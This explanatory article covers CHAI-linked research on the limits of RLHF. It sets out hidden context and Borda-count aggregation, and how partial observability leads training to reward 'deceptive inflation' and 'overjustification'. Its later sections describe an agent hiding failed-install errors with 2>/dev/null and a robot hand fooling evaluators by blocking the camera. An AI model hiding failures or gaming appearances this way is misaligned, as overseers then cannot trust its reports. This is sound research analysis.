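# CHAI research on the limits of RLHF: hidden context and partial observability

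## Learning a reward from human comparisons, and what can be missing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to collect as much reward as possible, using a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the system does. A programmer can write a rule that scores a finished game of chess, but nobody can write one for many other tasks, such as explaining something clearly or replying tactfully. People can still pick the better of two replies, and RLHF infers the reward from many such choices. Developers have applied RLHF or a variant of it to ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2, Claude and other widely used models.

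The inference can go wrong when either the learning algorithm or the people making the comparisons lack information. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied an algorithm that lacks some information about what shaped people's choices, such as who made them or what standard they used. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied people who see only part of what the system did. Both papers have ties to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Their main results are mathematical and are easiest to follow starting from the ideal case, in which no information is missing and the choices reveal enough to find the best behavior.

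### The procedure

Developers first collect comparisons, in which an evaluator sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. They then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives every output a score, and they adjust the scores until they predict the evaluators' choices well. (Siththaranjan and his coauthors call this model a utility function.) Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, to produce outputs that score highly. The reward model replaces the evaluators at this stage, so if it scores some kind of bad output too high, training pushes the policy toward that kind of output.

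A chatbot's answer to one prompt is the simplest case. The general theory also covers systems that act over many steps, such as an agent that installs software by typing commands. At each moment the agent's environment is in some state, and each action leads to a new state. Every state carries a reward, and the total over a whole sequence of states is the return:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

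The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If three successive states carry rewards of 0, 2 and 3, the return is 5 with γ = 1 and 4.23 with γ = 0.9. Evaluators in this setting compare two whole sequences. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the average return over the sequences it produces. The chatbot case is a one-step sequence in which the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the return is the reward for that answer.

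Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the evaluators' choices. Missing information causes the same problems for these methods because, as Lang and colleagues point out, they still maximize an implicit reward that matches those choices.

Developers now use other training signals alongside human comparisons. These include AI feedback, in which a model evaluates outputs against written principles, and rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. Human judgment matters most where no automatic check exists.

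### From choice rates to values

Evaluators are not perfectly consistent, so a reward model needs some account of how often they pick the better output. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Let d be the value of output A minus the value of output B. Then

P(evaluator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When two outputs have equal value, people choose each one half the time. As the difference in value grows, they choose the worse output less often.

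| Gap in value (d) | Chance of picking the better output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Each gap corresponds to exactly one choice rate, so the choice rate also determines the gap. If evaluators pick A with probability p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). A choice rate of 80% implies a gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

Lang and colleagues also include a number, β, which multiplies the gap and measures how closely choices follow value. With β = 2, a gap of 1 means people choose the higher-value option 88% of the time instead of 73%. If developers get β wrong, all the inferred gaps are off by the same factor, which doesn't change the best policy.

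Fitting the reward model uses the same formula. For each comparison, the model's scores imply a probability for the evaluator's choice, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Scores that put the evaluator's choice ahead by 1 give a penalty of 0.31, while scores that put it behind by 1 give 1.31. Fitting means lowering the average penalty over the dataset.

### What the choices reveal when nothing is missing

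Suppose evaluators compare three summaries many times, picking A over B 80% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The reward gaps are 1.39 and 1, so A is ahead of C by 2.39, and the model predicts that evaluators pick A over C about 92% of the time. If the real rate were 70%, no single set of rewards could fit all three rates under this model.

The choices determine only these differences between values. Values of 2.39, 1 and 0 for A, B and C predict exactly the same choices as values of 12.39, 11 and 10. This ambiguity is harmless for training, because adding a constant to every return shifts every policy's average equally. Suppose one policy produces A half the time and C half the time, and another always produces B. They average 1.19 and 1 on the lower scale, and 11.19 and 11 on the higher scale, so the mixed policy's average is 0.19 higher on both. With a chatbot, the constant can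 also differ from prompt to prompt without affecting training, since evaluators compare answers to the same prompt and the policy does not choose which prompt it gets.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out in general which reward functions would produce identical data, even if the data were unlimited. For Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete sequences, they proved that two kinds of change to the reward leave the data the same. One is any change to the reward for steps that can never happen in the training environment. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state, the same number for every possible starting state, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a full sequence, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state),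 so individual rewards change but every return shifts by the same constant.

Lang and colleagues restate the result in terms of returns. The choice probabilities determine the return of every possible sequence up to an additive constant, which is enough to find the best policy but not to recover the reward of each state. The result holds only for the environment in which the comparisons were made. If the system later reaches states that could not occur there, the comparisons do not constrain the rewards of those states, and their scores depend on how the network happens to generalize.

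The guarantee depends on evaluators making mistakes. An evaluator who always picked the better summary would choose A over B and B over C 100% of the time. Values of 2.39, 1 and 0 fit that record, but so do 1.1, 1 and 0, which give the mixed policy an average of only 0.55, so it does worse than always producing B. Error-free choices show how the summaries rank, but not whether mixing A and C is better than always producing B. Skalse and colleagues found that for most of the data sources they studied, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the aim is an optimal policy in the same environment, but error-free comparisons were a notable exception.

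The estimate of how much better A is therefore depends entirely on the choice formula's assumption that an 80% choice rate means a gap of 1.39. Skalse and colleagues caution that their result relies very heavily on this exact form of noise, which many other kinds of human error would not share. The result also requires unlimited data, so that the choice rate for each pair is known exactly. Real datasets are finite, and a neural network has to estimate the rest.

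### Four assumptions about evaluators

Even with unlimited data and the right choice formula, the guarantee needs four further assumptions about the people who give the feedback:

1. Their preferences come from a reward function. Real preferences grow out of habits, rules of thumb and employers' instructions, and it is not obvious that one number per outcome can represent them.
2. All evaluators share the same reward function.
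3. They are competent to judge the work. An evaluator who cannot follow a proof or a piece of code may prefer the wrong one even with all of it on the screen.
4. They see everything the system did that matters to its value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues drop the assumption that evaluators share a reward function. In their model, each evaluator picks the output they value more, and choice rates fall between 0 and 100% because circumstances vary between comparisons. An 80% rate may then mean that four evaluators in five firmly prefer A and the fifth firmly prefers B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same reward gap, 1.39, as it would for one person who chose A 80% of the time. The gap is also the same whether the fifth evaluator mildly dislikes A or would suffer badly from it.

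Siththaranjan and his coauthors use "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' choices but isn't given to the reward model. It includes differences between people, day-to-day variation in one evaluator's judgment, and the missing labels when developers merge comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness without recording which is which. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the work, gave the example of summaries. Developers assume that choices between summaries depend only on quality, but they may also depend on facts about the evaluator that the reward model isn't given. Siththaranjan and his coauthors proved that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count.

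Lang and colleagues keep a single evaluator with fixed values but drop the assumption that this person sees everything. They justify the single evaluator by citing cases where a written policy or constitution guides the choices. In their model, the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and compares expected returns under that belief. Training on these choices can produce two failures, which they call deceptive inflation and overjustification. They acknowledge that real people are not Boltzmann-rational, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

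Both groups derive their central results assuming unlimited comparisons, so more feedback of the same kind would not solve either problem. It would only make the estimates of the misleading choice rates more precise.

### The two papers

Anand Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw of UC Berkeley contributed equally to the 2023 paper, which they wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An earlier version, *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, appeared at a 2023 workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. They posted the full paper on December 13, 2023, and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024.

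CHAI's connection to this paper is indirect. The acknowledgments list fellowships from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences but do not mention CHAI. However, CHAI's *Our People* page lists Hadfield-Menell as a PhD student there from 2013 to 2020, and its *Research* page includes other 2023 papers that Laidlaw and Siththaranjan coauthored.

The 2024 paper is more clearly CHAI work. Leon Lang, of the University of Amsterdam, wrote it with Davis Foote, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan, Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons, all of UC Berkeley. Russell and Dragan are on CHAI's faculty, CHAI hosted Lang during part of the project, and all six thank Open Philanthropy for supporting the center. Emmons and Foote conceived the project in parallel. Foote proved the theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification, and Lang proved the main results on how much can be learned from an evaluator's choices when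 the evaluator's limited view is known. The paper appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2024.

The papers use "partial observability" in opposite senses. Siththaranjan and colleagues use it for one form of hidden context, in which the human sees something that the learning algorithm does not. Their example is an evaluator whose preferences depend on the day of the week or the month, while the reward model ignores the date. Lang and colleagues use it for cases where the evaluator has the limited view, such as a ChatGPT user who rates an answer without seeing the web pages that the system consulted. The public summary, CHAI's *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), adds to the confusion by describing the assistant as the one with the limited view. It is clearer to use "hidden context" for what the reward model lacks and "partial observability" for what the evaluator cannot see.

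## When evaluators differ: why the reward model ranks outputs by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an output as u(a, z), where a is the output and z is the hidden context, which the reward model never receives. In any one context, the evaluator picks the output with the higher value and chooses at random if the two are equal. A dataset mixes many contexts together, so even unlimited comparisons reveal only one number for each pair:

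p(a, b) = the share of contexts in which a has the higher value, counting ties as half

Depending on the dataset, z may identify the person who made each choice or the criterion that person applied, such as helpfulness or harmlessness in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. It can also represent random errors in an evaluator's judgment, in which case u(a, z) = μ(a) + z(a), where μ(a) is the underlying value of output a and z(a) is the error in judging it.

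Siththaranjan and his coauthors illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, which answers they find helpful. Students from these families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

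Suppose that 80% of users are high-income and that mentioning the grant reduces a response's value to each of them by 1 unit. If it adds 20 units for each low-income user, the average effect is a gain of 3.2 units. If it adds only 2, the average effect is a loss of 0.4. In both cases, users make the same choices, with 80% against mentioning the grant.

### From choices to a Borda count

The Borda count began as a voting rule. Each voter ranks the m candidates, and a candidate gets m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to 0, as Stanford's online textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains. Siththaranjan and his coauthors use an equivalent definition, in which an output's Borda count is its average win rate against all the outputs, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

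Their Theorem 3.1 states that a fitted reward model scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The reason is that fitting stops when no small change to any score would lower the average penalty. For each output a, this happens when

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where r is the fitted score, σ is the sigmoid function, and both sums run over all outputs c. The left side is the total of the win rates that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the total of the actual ones. Fitting therefore matches each output's total, even if it gets the individual pairs wrong. A higher score also means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, and so a higher predicted total. Since the predicted and actual totals are equal, the scores must rank outputs by their actual totals, which is the Borda ranking.

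The proof also covers training with a small penalty on large scores, because the extra term rises with the score too. It assumes that the model can give any output any score, which a real neural network can only approximate. To test the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on artificial outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an output's value equaled its number. From 0.8 up, its value was equally likely to be twice its number or zero, so expected utility, the average value over the hidden context, kept rising up to 1. The Borda count falls at 0.8 from about 0.9 to 0.45, because each output above that point loses to every output below it half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

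### An output that beats both rivals and comes second

In the Pell Grant example, the majority prefers the worse option. The same problem can arise even when the majority is right about every pair of outputs, as Siththaranjan and his coauthors show with a three-output case (Proposition 3.3).

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 60% of contexts | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value in 30% of contexts | 0 | 3 | 2 |
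| Value in 10% of contexts | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Evaluators pick a over b 60% of the time, a over c 60% of the time, and b over c 90% of the time. Output a has the highest expected utility and wins most comparisons with each of the others, but b has the higher Borda count because it beats c so often. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these rates gives scores of about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. The model predicts that a beats b 46% of the time and c 74% of the time. The real rate is 60% in both cases, but the predictions have the same total, 1.2. A policy trained only to maximize the score would always produce b, which has an expected utility of 2.8, compared with 6 for a.

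The size of a's advantage has no effect on this result. Siththaranjan and his coauthors prove that the Borda count averages an output's percentile across contexts, where the percentile is roughly the share of outputs it beats. In the contexts where a is worth 10, its percentile would be the same if it were worth 4.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Theorem 3.2 shows that the two rankings agree when hidden context makes each output's value vary independently around its average, with the same distribution (such as normal or uniform) for every output. An output with a higher average then has a better chance of beating any third output, so it also has a higher Borda count. For example, a tired evaluator who misjudges every summary by a similar random amount does not change the order. The three-output case does not meet the condition because a's value varies between 0 and 10 while c's never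 changes.

When the condition fails, a better algorithm may not help. The proof of Theorem 3.4 uses two outputs, a and b, and two equally common contexts. Output a is always worth 0. In one case, b is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second, for an average of 1. In the other case, b is worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Evaluators split evenly between a and b in both cases, so any algorithm that always produces the same ranking from the same data must rank the outputs wrongly in one of them.

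This proof assumes that people always pick the output they value more. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, so a single evaluator's choices can be used to estimate how much more they value one output than another. But when the data mixes evaluators without identifying them, the Borda ranking can still differ from the ranking by average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which all evaluators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula and value the first of two outputs at 0.5. For the second output, 90% of them assign a value of 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and assign −10. The first output has the higher average value, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second has the higher Borda count, 0.53 against 0.47.

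Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can always learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. This holds for any continuous choice formula with at least two outputs and two types of people. They credit an earlier proof for the Bradley–Terry formula to *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025). They also show that a broad class of estimators, including most practical ones, cannot recover how much the strength of people's preferences varies. Recording which pairs of choices came from the same person is enough to estimate that variation.

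### An incentive to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count can reward evaluators for misstating their preferences. Suppose three evaluators rank the outputs a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, b wins with 7 points, while a has 6 and c has 2. The three who prefer a can make it win by reporting a, c, b, which leaves a with 6 points but gives c 5 and b 4.

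In RLHF, the three evaluators would only have to pick c whenever they compared it with b. This works because a Borda count treats two outputs as further apart when more outputs are ranked between them, and the false reports put c between a and b. Other voting rules have similar weaknesses. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that can elect each of three or more candidates either sometimes gives voters a reason to misreport or lets one voter decide every outcome.

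Siththaranjan and his coauthors derive the incentive from voting theory and offer no evidence that evaluators act on it. One person among thousands has little influence and rarely knows how the others will choose. The risk is greater when a group coordinates or when a few people supply most of the comparisons on a topic.

### Which outputs evaluators compare

Theorem 3.1 also assumes that developers sample all pairs equally often. Suppose they never ask anyone to compare b with c in the three-output case. In the remaining data, output a beats each rival 60% of the time. The reward model fits both rates exactly by scoring output a higher than b and c by 0.41, so a now ranks first. If developers then add comparisons of b with c, b overtakes a once that pair appears more than half as often as each of the others, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

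Shirali and colleagues study this effect in direct preference optimization, which ranks outputs by their win rate against the mix of outputs in the dataset. In one of their examples, raising a third output's share of that mix from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Procaccia and his coauthors prove that adding near-duplicate outputs can also significantly change the rewards that standard RLHF learns, and they propose giving less weight to outputs that closely resemble others.

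Shirali and his coauthors tested how often sampling matters for real opinions, using 1,519 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. In half of the cases where the ranking changed, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change it. The 20% is only a rough guide to RLHF, because the group values are estimates that depend on an assumed choice formula and survey answers are not chatbot outputs.

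Real datasets are unlikely to sample pairs evenly. According to the Stanford chapter, developers may collect more comparisons of long or controversial outputs, and different groups of evaluators may judge different pairs. In those cases, the fitted scores may not follow a simple Borda count.

### How far below the best average

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how bad the results can get. It lets each person's utilities range from 0 to 1 and assumes that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with β measuring how closely choices follow utility. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

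If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The bound is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5, and about 5 when β is 10. With β at 5, a person picks a perfect output over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. The bound gets worse as evaluators become more consistent. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that when choices always follow the order of utilities, they do not reveal how strong a preference is.

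The proof uses a population in which every comparison splits 50–50. With β at 5, about 9% of people value a at 1 and every other output at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and each other output at 0.04. The minority's strong preference for a cancels out the majority's mild preference against it, so no method can tell a from the rest using the comparisons. Yet a's average utility is about 0.092, while each other output's is 0.036.

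A Borda count can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the minimum, or 6.4 when β is 5, and that for large β it is at least about twice the minimum. Developers also keep the policy close to the model they started with, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses an extreme example in which most comparisons involve an output that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the outputs that the policy can realistically choose between.

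Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the minimum. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in head-to-head choices on average. In the three-output case, it would always produce output a. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, because with two options it follows the majority.

Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Shirali and his coauthors simulated three types of evaluators, who preferred long, short and medium-length chatbot responses. An ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group, and a method given each person's group memberships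 reduced it to 1.08.

### Whether average utility is the right target

These results count any departure from expected utility as a loss, but expected utility isn't obviously the right goal. The Pell Grant example is the best argument for it, since a small convenience for most users should not outweigh a student's chance to pay for college. Siththaranjan and his coauthors accept this but warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A Borda count limits that influence because evaluators can rank an output no higher than first, however strongly they prefer it.

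Shirali and colleagues defend the average on technical grounds. Choices reveal each person's values only up to an added constant, so a sensible way of combining people's values should not depend on those constants. Suppose one person values X at 0 and Y at 3, and another values X at 2 and Y at 1. A rule that protects the worst-off person picks Y, because Y's lowest value is 1 and X's is 0. Adding 10 to both of the first person's values changes none of that person's choices, but the rule now picks X, whose lowest value has risen to 2. The average favors Y both times. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards are unaffected by such constants, and they consider equal weights the natural choice.

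Their own example of summaries shows a drawback of ranking by average value. One type of reader values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type reverses these values, and a third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. The Borda count favors medium summaries, which Shirali and his coauthors call promoting mediocrity. But a developer who must choose one length for all readers could reasonably prefer the medium summary, because all three types get some value from it, while two of the three get none from a long one.

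The average also requires different people's utilities to be on a common scale, which comparisons cannot establish. Gölz and colleagues limit everyone's utilities to the same range. This keeps any one person from dominating the average, but it is also a choice about how much each person's preferences count. Shirali and coauthors acknowledge that how to combine preferences is a social and policy question, and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. The case for the average is strongest when some people clearly have more at stake than others and there is independent evidence of this, as with financial aid.

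### Whether written instructions make evaluators alike

Differences between people matter less if evaluators set their own preferences aside. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Lang calls it "somewhat reasonable" to assume that evaluators share a reward function. Companies probably train evaluators to follow a model specification, which describes how the system should behave, and this would make their choices more alike. This is Lang's opinion, offered without data.

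Siththaranjan and colleagues reply, in effect, that evaluators may read the same instructions differently and apply different criteria that no one records. One of their checks suggests how much disagreement can remain. They had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel part of HH-RLHF, using instructions based on those given to the human evaluators. When it applied the same criterion as the original evaluator, it agreed with that evaluator's choice 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They say this is similar to how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its evaluators.

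That figure does not settle the matter, because some of the disagreement may be random error, which leaves the ranking intact if it affects all outputs equally. The instructions also asked for overall judgment, and a detailed specification might leave less room for interpretation. Lang's argument is plausible for trained evaluators working from a detailed document, but measuring how far their criteria converge would require repeated judgments of the same outputs by different people.

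Even perfect agreement among evaluators would not settle whose preferences should count, because the people who wrote the specification would have made that choice in advance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats evaluators' instructions as part of "ballot design", along with the choice of which outputs to show. A specification also has no effect on feedback from ordinary users, such as the students in the Pell Grant example, who judge answers by their own needs.

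## When evaluators see only part of the work: deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator who cannot see part of the work can reward the wrong behavior, even if everyone shares the evaluator's values. Lang and colleagues describe an AI agent that installs software by typing commands, while the evaluator reads only a log of the output. Adding `2>/dev/null` to a command keeps its error messages out of the log. An agent that fails and hides the errors can therefore leave the same log as an agent that never tried.

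### Training for how the work looks

In their model, the system sees the full state at every step. Each state produces an observation for the evaluator, such as a line in the log or nothing at all. The evaluator knows that the view is partial and cares about what really happened. From the observations, this person forms a belief, which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might have occurred, and judges the work by its expected return under that belief. If a log could come from a run worth 1 or a run worth −5, and both seem equally likely, the evaluator treats the log as worth −2. In symbols, the apparent return of a sequence s is

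G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where O(s) is what the evaluator saw, B is the belief, G is the true return, and the sum runs over every sequence s′. The belief need not be rational, and the main results hold for any set of probabilities.

The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to apparent returns. Ordinary RLHF fits the reward model as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it recovers the apparent return instead of the true one. Any two runs that leave the same log get the same score. Reinforcement learning then maximizes a policy's average apparent return (its apparent value, J_obs) instead of its average true return (its true value, J).

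### Two errors and two failures

The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate a sequence's return. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which the apparent return falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's average errors are the averages of E⁺ and E⁻ over the sequences it produces.

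Lang and colleagues define both failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value.

Emmons illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. If the child sweeps dirt under the couch, that is deceptive inflation. If the child carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it while trying to watch television, that is overjustification. Overjustification gives the parents a more accurate picture of the work, but it also slows the cleaning and interrupts their program.

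Theorem 4.5 states that if ordinary RLHF produces a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof needs only one identity. For any sequence, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so the apparent return minus the true return equals E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

J_obs − J = (average E⁺) − (average E⁻)

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy and a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the RLHF policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true value is overjustification. The loss in true value cannot exceed the increase in the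 gap.

The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the best policy for the learned scores. It also assumes that the truly best policy is not the best-looking one, that the policy RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and that the reward model can give any score to any whole sequence. Emmons notes that a system inferring a reward for each state might do better, because it could learn that the approval was for the useful step and drop the wasteful display that came with it.

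### Installing software

In the worked example, the agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics chips. The drivers alone are worth 1, and the drivers plus a working CUDA are worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. Hiding the error lowers the total to −5.

Some logs show the driver installation but don't mention CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and hidden the error. The evaluator's suspicion, q, is the probability they assign to a hidden failure, so they value such a log at 1 − 6q. The table gives the results for two combinations of suspicion and the chance that CUDA installs successfully.

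| After installing the drivers | True value (success 0.5, suspicion 0.5) | Apparent value (same case) | True value (success 0.1, suspicion 0.9) | Apparent value (same case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With even odds of success, the best policy is to try CUDA and log any errors. RLHF instead selects hiding errors, because a failure then leaves a log that looks worth −2 instead of −4. The average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, so this is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors loses its advantage when the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 5/6, because the silent log then looks worse than a logged failure.

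With a success chance of 0.1, the agent should stop after the drivers. But when the log shows nothing further, the evaluator is 90% sure that a failure was hidden, and so estimates the value of stopping at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects attempting the installation with every failure logged, even though it fails nine times in ten. Compared with stopping, this removes an average underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true value by 3.5, so it counts as overjustification.

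No level of suspicion would make RLHF produce an agent that stops in this second case. An agent that tries CUDA and hides its errors leaves the same silent log as a stopping agent if it fails and a better log if it succeeds, so it always looks better than the stopping agent. Even an evaluator with no suspicion would see hiding as worth 2 and stopping as worth 1. Suspicion above 5/6 still helps somewhat, since logged failures lower true value by 3.5 compared with stopping, while hidden ones lower it by 4.4.

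The two failures can also occur together. In a second example, the agent installs Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The NumPy installation logs errors if it fails but is silent if it succeeds, unless the agent asks for a long report, which the evaluator dislikes. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the report carries a penalty of 1. The true value is then 3 for a quiet installation, 2.5 for an installation with the report, and 1 for stopping after Python. An evaluator who is 90% confident that silence means success values stopping at 5.5 and the quiet installation at 2.75, so RLHF selects an agent that never installs NumPy. Compared with the quiet installation, this raises overestimation from 0 to 4.5, lowers underestimation from 0.25 to 0, and reduces the true value by 2. If the evaluator is only 10% confident, RLHF selects the installation with the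 unwanted report.

Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by fitting reward models to a simulated evaluator's choice probabilities and computing the best policy for each. In the CUDA example, the policy changed at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. In the NumPy example, the predictions failed at only four of the settings they tried. These tests confirm the algebra in very small environments, without a language model.

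### Intent, baselines and the price of information

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan questioned Emmons about the definitions. The word "deceptive" usually implies an intention to mislead, but the definition refers only to the policy's behavior and the evaluator's beliefs. Whether a policy counts as deceptive can therefore depend on how badly the evaluator reasons. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator and an owner who somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house.

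Emmons answered that the team deliberately left the system's internal reasoning out of the definition. A system can learn by trial and error that an action earns approval without modeling anyone's mind. If opening the refrigerator reliably earned a thumbs up, training would reinforce it. This is a good reason to treat deceptive inflation as a failure of training, but the theorem is not evidence that a system intends to deceive anyone.

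Filan also questioned using the truly best policy as the baseline. A policy that leaves the evaluator too optimistic would not count as deceptive if the best policy happens to mislead slightly more, and a policy might count as deceptive only because it teaches the evaluator less than a very informative best policy does. Emmons said the team had considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but found that the choice changed the definition's meaning too much.

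Emmons believed, without having checked, that the theorem would fail for an arbitrary reference policy. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that the result does hold for any reference policy that is truly better but looks worse. Developers could therefore compare two versions of a system without knowing the ideal policy, if they had some independent measure of true value. However, the labels still describe a policy only relative to another. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which a suboptimal policy is better than it looks and an optimal one is worse than it looks.

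Filan suggested that overjustification may not be bad for someone who worries about hidden misbehavior and wants to design a better system next time. Emmons agreed that it is more a trade-off between getting the task done and staying informed than a new danger, and accepted Filan's description of it as a tax on caution. How serious it is depends on what the return includes. If the return already counts the value of being informed, a report whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks does not lower the true return, so it is not overjustification. If the return leaves out the benefit to later training, a developer might reasonably accept the loss during testing. An agent that attempts hopeless installations for every customer would be harder to defend.

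### Whether accurate beliefs would solve the problem

Filan asked whether the failures would disappear if evaluators had accurate beliefs. Emmons said they would if the evaluator's estimate always matched the true return, but that even a perfect reasoner may not have enough evidence. The paper's appendix proves that if the evaluator knows the exact policy under review, understands the environment and reasons by Bayes' rule, the policy's apparent value equals its true value, even when the evaluator observes nothing.

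This requires the belief to change with every policy. In the first CUDA case, a suspicion of 0.5 is accurate if half of the silent logs come from hidden failures. RLHF then trains the agent to always hide its errors, so every silent log comes from a hidden failure and the accurate suspicion becomes 1. Evaluators who noticed the change and gave new feedback would push the agent back to honest logging.

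New feedback does not fix the second case. If the agent always stops, the accurate suspicion is 0, but hiding looks better than stopping to an evaluator with no suspicion. If the agent hides, suspicion should rise to 1, which makes honest logging look best. Once the agent logs its errors, silent logs no longer appear, so nothing corrects the evaluator's suspicion of them, and the agent keeps attempting bad installations.

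Evaluators might try to compensate by strategically making choices that contradict their beliefs about the individual logs. Lang and colleagues show that this cannot always work. In their example, outcomes b and c look identical to evaluators, c is the best outcome, and attempts at c occasionally end in a third outcome, a. If evaluators favor the appearance that b and c share, the system chooses b because b always produces that appearance. If they favor the appearance of a, the system chooses a. Evaluators therefore cannot get the system to choose c by preferring one appearance over the other.

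### Evidence from trained systems

Lang and colleagues cite an early OpenAI experiment that closely matches their model. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using human comparisons of its movements. The evaluators had enough time and skill to judge the task, but they saw the scene from only one angle and mistook a hand placed between the camera and the ball for a successful grasp.

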